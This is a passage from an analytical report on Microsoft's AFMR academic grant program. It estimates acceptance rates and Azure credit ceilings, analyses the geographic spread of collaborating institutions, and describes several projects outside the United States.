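Applicants to the program came from 33 countries, and grantees as of May 2024 came from 17. If Microsoft counted places such as Hong Kong the same way in both figures, at least 16 of the 33 countries had no grantee by then, and at least 14 still had none by 2025.

Researchers at 170 universities applied, and 117 institutions had grantees in May 2024, so at least 53 of those universities had received no award by then. The number is probably higher, because the 117 include institutions that joined through the pilot or the later MSI call.

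The count of principal investigators (212) is slightly higher than the count of projects (200), possibly because some projects had two leaders or because Microsoft added a few projects between March and May.

Between May 2024 and the 2025 report, the program added about six institutions and two countries. This is consistent with a program that mostly stopped growing after its first year, and it suggests that Microsoft may not have run the call for proposals it announced for 2024. An open call on the scale of the first, which drew applicants from 170 universities, would probably have brought in more than six new institutions. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the winners could have worked mostly at institutions that already had grants, and Microsoft did not update its count of investigators.

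### The acceptance rate

Microsoft has not disclosed how many of the fall 2023 proposals it accepted. The acceptance rate can't be calculated by dividing 200 projects by 400 proposals, which would give 50 percent, because some of the 200 never went through the open call. The Microsoft feature article that gives the figure of 200 describes two of the pilot teams, at KAIST and North Carolina A&T, as grantees. The total probably also includes the ten MSI awards, which Microsoft had announced six weeks earlier.

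Excluding those ten awards and the four known pilot projects, at most 186 of the 200 projects came from the open call. That would be 47 percent of 400 proposals, or slightly more if "close to 400" meant 380 or 390, so Microsoft probably accepted no more than about half. This estimate assumes that Microsoft had made all of the fall awards by March 2024, that each accepted proposal became one project, and that the actual number of projects was close to 200.

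The figures do not give a useful minimum for the acceptance rate. The pilot may have had more than four projects, and Microsoft may have invited other researchers privately. If 50 of the 200 projects came from the pilot or private invitations, the acceptance rate was about 38 percent. If 100 did, it was 25 percent. Microsoft could have made the rate clear to researchers considering similar programs by publishing the number of awards from each call.

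### A ceiling on the credits

If all 212 principal investigators had received the fall call's maximum of $20,000 in Azure credits, the total would have been $4.24 million, or about $36,000 for each of the 117 institutions. Adding $50,000 in cash for each of the ten MSI recipients brings the total to $4.74 million.

The actual total could easily have been lower. Some awards may have been smaller, and two investigators leading the same project may have shared an award. Microsoft's figure of 212 also includes people with access to Azure OpenAI Service, who may not each have had their own credits.

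But the total could also have been higher, because the calculation assumes that nobody received a second award and that no pilot grant exceeded $20,000. Microsoft has confirmed neither assumption, and some grantees seem to have kept their access well after the fall credits expired in January 2024. Renewing 50 awards in full, for example, would have added $1 million. The $4.24 million figure is therefore a ceiling for one round of awards to the people counted in May 2024, not for everything the program gave out before it ended.

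### Where the collaborators are

The program's page names the participating institutions but mostly leaves out their countries. The list, Microsoft's *Our collaborators*, has 122 entries. All but one can be placed, in 18 countries and territories:

| Region | Entries | Share | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 73 | 60% | |
| Asia, except the Middle East | 19 | 16% | India 7, Hong Kong 3, South Korea 3, Japan 2, Singapore 2, Malaysia 1, Vietnam 1 |
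| Europe | 16 | 13% | United Kingdom 8, Germany 4, Spain 2, Denmark 1, Switzerland 1 |
| Canada | 8 | 7% | |
| Australia | 2 | 2% | |
| Middle East | 2 | 2% | Israel 1, United Arab Emirates 1 |
| Africa | 1 | 1% | South Africa 1 |
| Unknown | 1 | 1% | |

The list has some mistakes. UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas appears twice under slightly different names. The University of Toronto has one entry and its Scarborough campus another. One entry is for the "University of Berlin," though Berlin has several universities, and the entry for Charité, the city's university hospital, uses the same name. The unknown entry, the "University of Farmstead," is probably an error for another university, since none seems to go by that name.

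Removing the two duplicates, the second Berlin entry and Farmstead leaves 118 institutions. Of these, 72 (61 percent) are in the United States, so the mistakes barely affect the geographic breakdown. If Microsoft got its total of "over 123" by counting the entries on an earlier version of this list, that total is a few too high.

The country counts also differ. The list covers 18, counting Hong Kong as one, while Microsoft reported 19 in 2025. The difference may arise because "Farmstead" stands for a university in another country, or because Microsoft left a collaborator off the list.

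Nearly half of the identifiable entries outside the United States are in Canada, the United Kingdom or India. All seven Indian entries are national institutes that are very hard to get into: six Indian Institutes of Technology and the Indian Institute of Science. Malaysia's only entry is a branch of Monash, an Australian university. The only African institution is the University of Pretoria in South Africa.

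The list has no institution in Latin America, mainland China, France or Italy, despite their large research communities. OpenAI did not offer its models in mainland China, which may explain that gap, but this does not apply to Brazil, Mexico or France. A shortage of local contacts does not fully explain the gaps either, since no Kenyan university is on the list even though Microsoft has a research institute in Nairobi.

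Microsoft has not published how many researchers applied from each country, so it is impossible to tell whether Americans made up most of the list because more of them applied, because reviewers preferred their proposals, or because more of them joined without an open competition. A program that wants to reach other regions would need to know the reason, since wider advertising would help if too few researchers there applied but would do little about the other two causes.

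The list also includes each institution only once, however many grants it received, so the American share of grants could be quite different from 60 percent. The program's page on applications in particular fields, such as energy and robotics, provides a partial check. Of the 13 projects described there, eight (62 percent) are in the United States, including two at the University of Michigan. That is close to the share on the list, but the page covers only one of the program's nine subject areas.

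### Projects outside the United States

The same page describes five projects based in other countries:

- At the National University of Singapore, Jingxian Wang is trying to link data from many types of sensors without having to calibrate them elaborately.
- At EPFL in Switzerland, Josie Hughes is studying how models can help design soft robots that interact with people, using GPT-4, Codex and DALL-E 2.
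- At the University of Nottingham, Valerio Giuffrida wants to build models that can measure the traits of crops from images.
- At the University of Hong Kong, Yanchao Yang is using models to help robots learn physical skills with little or no human labeling.
- At the University of New South Wales, Imran Razzak is turning the materials science literature into structured data that researchers can search and reuse.

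These projects let a wider range of people work with the models, but the research could have happened almost anywhere. The same is true of a project at the Université de Montréal, where, according to Microsoft, researchers are exploring how language models could help design molecules and discover drugs. Montréal is a major center of AI research, and its entry on the list includes Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

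The project at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology depends much more on its location. Researchers there planned to fine-tune a language model for Vietnamese. People who speak a language every day can notice errors that a foreign team would miss, and they have more reason to work on that language. Microsoft's article describes only the plan, so it does not show whether the model worked better than a general one.

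A project can also reach more countries than the program's list of institutions suggests. Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale of the University of Oxford reviewed 95 papers and found that the human feedback used to adjust language models usually came from small groups that did not represent the wider population. Kirk gave the example that a model asked to help plan a wedding is likely to describe a Western one with a white dress and roses.

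For their AFMR project, Kirk and Hale surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about how they used language models and what they wanted from them. The participants then talked with several models and rated the replies. The researchers planned to use Azure to train models on this feedback and to share the data.

The survey covered more than four times as many countries as the program had grantees in at the time. But it averaged only 20 participants per country, too few to describe what people in most of those countries want. The whole project counts as a single British university on the collaborator list.

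### Whether the program expanded abroad

AFMR was international from the beginning. The pilot included KAIST in South Korea and an astronomy project involving the Australian National University. The first open call accepted proposals from anywhere in the world.

The next documented group of grantees, the MSI recipients, was entirely American, but it accounts for only a small part of the American majority. Without its eight institutions, the United States would still have 57 percent of the entries on the list.

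The number of countries with grantees rose from 15 in March 2024 to 17 in May and 19 in 2025. Microsoft has not named the four additional countries. Some may have gained their first grantee, but Microsoft may also have corrected its records or changed how it counted.

The MSI recipients also appear to be the only group of AFMR grantees that Microsoft has described as a cohort. Microsoft mentions individual projects in Asia and Africa, but no separate AFMR call, budget or meeting for India, Africa or any other region outside the United States.

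Microsoft reached some of the missing regions through other programs, which are easy to confuse with AFMR. One of them, the AI & Society Fellows program, also held a global call in fall 2023. Microsoft says it chose 24 fellows from North America, Eastern Africa, Australia, Asia and Europe to work with its researchers for a year.

Another was the Global Perspectives Responsible AI Fellowship, which Microsoft runs with the Stimson Center, a US policy institute. It began with 15 fellows, who received a stipend to take part in discussions about AI in developing countries. Microsoft reported in 2025 that a second group of 20 included people from Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Microsoft therefore had ways to find experts in places where AFMR had no collaborators. But not all of these fellows were academics, and they joined discussions rather than running experiments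 on a model.

Viegas told Huizinga and colleagues in the 2025 podcast, "I want to see AFMR go more international."

AFMR did not expand much further, and its Microsoft Research page now carries a notice that the program "has reached its conclusion." AARI, which followed in December 2025, has projects in only five countries.

In 2026 Microsoft started another program for universities, the External Red Team Alliance, which supports independent research on the safety and security of AI. Microsoft says it gives unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents. These presumably include South America, which is not represented on AFMR's much longer list.
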